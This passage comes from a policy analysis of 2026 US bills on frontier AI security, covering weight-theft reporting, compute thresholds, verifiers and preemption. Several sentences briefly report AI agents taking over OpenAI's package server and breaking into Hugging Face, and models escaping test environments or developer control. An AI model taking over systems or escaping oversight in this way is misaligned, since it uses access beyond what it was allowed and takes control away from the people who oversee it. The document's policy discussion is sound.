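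Supporters of a national minimum want Congress to set one and let states go further. Their best argument is that if Congress cancelled the state laws without replacing them, a developer with no defence contract would have no specific legal duty even to have a plan for protecting its model weights. States can also test rules before Congress adopts them. Illinois's law will show whether auditors can check a developer's security without putting it at risk, and Congress could then copy the audit or avoid its mistakes.

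A federal minimum standard based only on the current state laws would be weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard, and wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce minimum safety measures. That power is the most useful thing Congress could add to protect model weights, because federal agencies know more than the states about which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

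The state laws leave room for a national incident reporting system. California and New York may let a developer follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of their own, if the federal rule is meant to address catastrophic risk. CISA's rule might not qualify, since Congress wrote the underlying law to address attacks on critical infrastructure. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

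## Security duties in the bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed security rules for AI since 2024, but none of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026. Under the first bills, agencies would mostly have gathered information and written advice. The latest bills would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block a dangerous model, and one specifies what a developer must do when someone steals its model weights.

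### From advice to a regulator

In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner (D-VA) and Thom Tillis (R-NC) introduced the Secure AI Act. The bill would have had NIST and CISA adapt the public lists of known software flaws that security teams rely on to cover AI. It would also have created a public database where companies could voluntarily report AI incidents, and it would have given the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in law. Each entry in a list of software flaws normally names the affected version and the patch. That format suits a flawed software package much better than a jailbreak, which may work on several companies' models and have no patch.

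That December, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced a far more demanding bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most capable models before deployment and assess whether they could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Developers would have had to meet cybersecurity standards, and the office could have blocked a deployment. The bill lapsed after Romney left the Senate two weeks later, but the main bills of December 2026 are similar in outline.

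The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which House members of both parties introduced in June 2025, returned to advice but focused on theft. The bill would require the NSA to write an "AI security playbook" explaining where developers and their data centres are vulnerable, which parts of a model would help a foreign rival most, and how to detect and stop theft. Congress included a similar instruction to the NSA in the intelligence part of the fiscal 2026 defence act. Companies may ignore the advice, but it could still be valuable because the NSA knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and few private security teams do.

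### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft covered education, research and the workforce as well as catastrophic risk, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a frontier AI framework, ArcaMax reported.

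The draft also included a GAO audit of how well developers protect model weights. Inspecting private companies would have been new for the GAO. The GAO works for Congress, which currently has little information about this protection besides the companies' own accounts.

Most of the argument over the draft was about its three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged that this preemption made it harmful overall. Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

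On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That bill drops the audit of weight security and has the GAO report only on the market for private companies that would verify developers' safety.

### What the July FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

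| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
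| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The spending test improves on the state laws, which count only revenue. A young company can spend billions of its investors' money on a frontier model while earning little revenue, and its weights are as useful to a thief as any other company's.

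A large developer's framework must include information on its "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Most of this wording comes from California's law, but "nonpublic" replaces the ambiguous "unreleased".

The July bill could also lead to a minimum level of protection, which the state laws lack. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks, including requirements on weight security. An ambitious official might require every large developer to withstand criminal groups and insiders, but because the power concerns what a framework must contain, a more cautious one might only ask for a fuller description. The penalties apply to violations of section 4, while the power to set minimum requirements is in section 3. Unless Congress adds a sentence to clarify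 that the penalties cover those requirements, a company whose framework fell short of the regulations could argue that no fine applied.

The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The verifier has the more useful job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. The bill treats them as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a poor test of weight security because a very useful model could pass with weak protections, even though stronger ones would reduce its benefits only slightly.

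Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, praised the bill for relying on verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes" (Capitol Releases). But the bill protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Losing its licence is a stronger threat to a verifier than being sued. The Under Secretary's rules must provide for revoking the licence if a model the verifier assessed turns out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

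### An intruder copies the weights

Suppose the July text were law and its reporting system were running. An intruder steals an administrator's password and uses it to copy the weights of a very large developer's newest model. A monitoring tool flags an unusual transfer at 9 a.m. on Monday. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, engineers confirm that the stolen account opened the weights file, but they can't yet tell whether a complete copy left the network.

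1. The company's lawyers check how much computation went into the model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the total is 10^26 operations or less, the bill doesn't require a report.
2. If the total is higher, the event is a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to the weights is enough, so the company doesn't have to wait until it knows what the intruder took. Nobody has to be hurt, which is the condition that weakens the state laws.
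3. The company has 72 hours from the moment it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Counting from Tuesday's confirmation, the deadline is 3 p.m. on Friday. A government lawyer might argue that Monday's alarm was enough, which would bring it forward to 9 a.m. on Thursday.
4. The report goes to the Under Secretary. It gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, and states whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. State attorneys general who have opted in also receive it.
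5. If the theft creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. A theft by terrorists might meet that test. One by a foreign intelligence service probably wouldn't.
6. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment by the company's verifier. If the verifier decides that its last favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days.

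A company that reports late risks a fine of up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day delay could cost $30 million. The company is not fined for the theft itself, but if the intruder succeeded because the company had abandoned a control promised in its framework, that is a separate violation, also fined by the day. A company that had promised two-person approval and gone without it for 200 days could owe up to $200 million. California's law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The larger fines would make broken promises expensive, but they would also give companies more reason to promise little unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements prevent it.

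The bill is weaker on what the government must do after it receives a report. The Under Secretary has to review the report and restrict it to staff who need to see it, but has no duty to pass it to the FBI or the NSA, or to warn other developers that the same intruder may be in their networks. Congress would receive only an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, with the first due by 1 January 2028. A committee could ask for more, but it might not know there was an incident to ask about.

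The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful offenders face up to ten years in prison. An order binds the developer and those who act together with it, so it would not bind someone who stole the model. After a theft, its main use would be to let the company keep using the model only under specified security measures, which might prevent another theft.

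Distillation doesn't count as an incident under the July text, because a distiller never accesses the weights. Stolen research notes don't count either, even if they explain how to build the model. "Loss of control" of a frontier model does count, with no minimum level of harm, but the bill doesn't define the term. If the term covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package server, OpenAI would have had to report the takeover to the Commerce Department before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

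### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of their computation had typically been too high.

A standard estimate of training computation shows how a strong model can stay under the line:

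C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of weights used on each token, and D is the number of training tokens. When the model reads a token, it performs about two operations with each of those weights, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight.

| Design | Weights working on each token | Training tokens | Operations | Over 10^26? |
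|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 1 trillion weights in use | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All of 1 trillion weights in use | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| 2.8 trillion weights, 16 of 896 experts in use | About 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |

The last row uses the shape of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and an assumed number of tokens. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and the weights that every token shares, so the true figure would be higher. To reach the threshold, it would have to be about 17 times the estimate.

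If Anthropic has trained even one model above the July bill's computation threshold, it counts as a frontier developer under the bill and needs a framework. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and only theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident. A thief could therefore steal one of the best models in the world without creating a duty to report under the bill, if that model was below the threshold. Outsiders would also struggle to tell which models the law covered, because usually only the developer knows how much computation it used.

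The Under Secretary couldn't fix this. The July text lets that official "by regulation increase" the thresholds and decide every two years whether an increase is warranted, but not lower them. This conflicts with the bill's own criteria, which require the Under Secretary to capture the models that present catastrophic risk and to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a developer in 2028 could match a model at today's threshold with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the Under Secretary could still only raise the threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also describes a power only to increase the thresholds. To close the gap, a revision has to replace "increase" with a verb that also allows reductions.

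There are two arguments for letting thresholds rise but not fall. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Developers planning a training run also want to know that the law won't expand to cover it halfway through. Congress could address this second concern by requiring notice before any reduction, as the July bill already does for increases, which take effect at least 180 days after publication.

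A better definition would also cover any model about as capable as those above the threshold. But developers can measure capability properly only after training, and the weights need protection before then. Congress would probably have to keep a computation or spending test to decide which developers must have security in place, and add a capability test to decide which finished models stay protected. EU law already lets the European Commission designate models below the EU's threshold.

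### The three main proposals in December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had three serious proposals to compare, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones.

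| | FRONTIER Act, July text | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Main requirement | A published framework that includes weight security | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Compliance with safety standards set by the government |
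| Who verifies | Auditors and licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Consequences | Fines of up to $1 million a day; emergency orders | Government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval; government can block a dangerous model | Civil penalties; liability to third parties; emergency orders |
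| Stronger state laws | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Status | Introduced 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925 | Proposed; not law | Introduced; not law | Discussion draft |

Schiff argued in September for "truly independent" monitors inside AI companies who can report what they find (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the regulator a simple way to insist on good security, because it could refuse approval to a company that can't show how it protects its weights. But the weights are worth stealing from late in training, which may be months before a developer applies for approval, and a model kept for internal research might never need it.

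Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would test models before internal use and again before release, so the tests would cover a model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is close to what Paul Ohm recommended to the Senate. The draft also lets CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Evaluators on the premises could notice poor control over access to weights, if the standards cover it, but they would also be new insiders of interest to foreign intelligence services.

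The bill outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) would include safety frameworks and incident reporting. Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. The details of the final text will matter more for protecting model weights than the outline's ambition. A short definition that counts any theft as an incident, like the one in the July FRONTIER text, could protect weights more than a large programme that tests only what models can do.

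Members also have to choose between private and government testers. In comments on a June 2026 blueprint for frontier AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that a check before release is only as strong as the agency running it. Because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, it thought government testing could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors built from scratch. That seems right for the security of model weights, where the most useful knowledge about attackers is classified, but government testing would require a much larger agency than CAISI is now.

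All these bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Narrower bills

Some members have addressed one problem at a time. A House bill of 25 June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That would help officials decide which models' weights most need guarding, though they wouldn't learn from reports of capabilities whether someone had stolen a model.

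Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports an emergency shutdown, or "kill switch", for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). A switch on the developer's servers could have stopped OpenAI's agents if someone had decided in time to use it, but it would not stop a stolen copy running in another country.

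Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for AI companies, along with a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. A duty of care could cover the security of model weights without mentioning it, because a court could find that a company protecting dangerous weights with a single password had breached that duty. The company would learn exactly what the duty required only after losing a case.

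The bill most directly about attacks on developers is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Schiff and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced on 23 July with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. It addresses the antitrust fears about sharing information that Chris Meserole described to the House in June. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the exemption would protect two kinds of cooperation:

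- sharing information in good faith about an AI security risk, if the only purpose is to prevent, investigate or mitigate it
- agreeing to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models, if the companies give written notice first

The bill is modeled on the 2015 information-sharing act but written for AI, so companies would no longer have to wonder whether distillation fits an older definition. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that abuse the exemption. Obernolte and Trahan are cosponsors, and Google has endorsed the bill.

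The word "exclusive" could cause trouble, because a developer that helps a rival identify a distiller protects both national security and its own sales, and a cautious lawyer might ask whether a purpose with a commercial benefit is still exclusive. Sharing would also remain voluntary. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argued that companies would at least "lose the excuse for staying silent". This proposal is probably the most likely to pass, because it has sponsors from both parties in both chambers and imposes no new duties on developers.

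### Delay and cost

Congress is slow, and the agencies that carry out its laws are often slower. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not start until 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

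The July FRONTIER text sets earlier deadlines for reporting and later ones for verification. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, the reporting system would be due by 28 December and large developers' frameworks by 1 July 2028. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the Under Secretary granting the first suitable licence. If that happened in spring 2028, they would have until spring 2029.

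CISA's experience with the 2022 incident-reporting law suggests that even these dates are optimistic. Congress can reduce the risk of delay by writing the essential duties into the law. The July text nearly does this for theft. It contains the definition, the deadline and the fine, but no fallback, such as an existing office to receive reports until the new system is ready.

Industry's objection to cost is weaker for these bills than for most regulation. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defended the July bill by saying it focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). If verification cost $20 million a year, a company that barely reached the top tier would pay $60 million over three years, or 0.6% of what it spent on AI development.

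Paying for the regulator may be harder. Under the July text, developers' fees cover only the cost of registration. Congress would have to provide money each year for licensing verifiers and reviewing reports.

### Models with public weights

Jack Cable told the House that models with public weights are only a couple of months behind the best private ones. If he is right, a would-be thief can wait and download a model nearly as good, so forcing companies to spend heavily on guarding weights may achieve little.

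The argument works for old models but is much less convincing for new ones, because even two months' warning helps defenders, and developers' unreleased models can be more advanced than any available to customers.

A second worry is that security duties could stop companies from publishing weights at all. The July text avoids this by covering only nonpublic weights. Releasing a model's weights may count as a substantial modification, which would require the developer to publish a new report on the model, including any assessment of its catastrophic risks. MONITOR's licensing would be a heavier burden. A regulator can suspend a service that runs on a company's servers but can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so it might refuse approval more often for models whose weights will be published. That would frustrate their developers, but the inability to recall the weights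 is also the best reason to check such models before release.

### Preemption and Anthropic's draft

The July FRONTIER text would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, though a state might argue that a law it has already passed isn't "new".

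On theft, the exchange would have benefited both developers and the public. Companies would have had a single federal report to file, and the government would have learned of thefts that hurt nobody. But the clause protects anyone who trains an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, so a state could not have responded to Kaplan's figures by requiring reports about smaller models. The bill also gives no protection to employees who report problems, though it lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially.

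Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected to the June draft, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax). None of the three December proposals displaces stronger state laws. Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, cited the room it leaves for states as one of its merits. Developers may therefore face several sets of rules, which will make it harder to win over Republicans who want a single set.

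Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would override some state laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

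Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Some of that criticism also applies to the July FRONTIER text. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion for its emergency orders, and it forbids every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on those grounds in any other way. However, the FRONTIER text covers more dangers than the draft, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. It also requires verifiers to obtain a licence and prove their independence, not just register.

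An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's draft by listing its requirements for developers, including that they "maintain a robust security program" (New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026)). A duty to maintain good security is better than a duty to describe whatever security a company has, but its value would depend on who decides what "robust" means and whether that person could inspect the servers.
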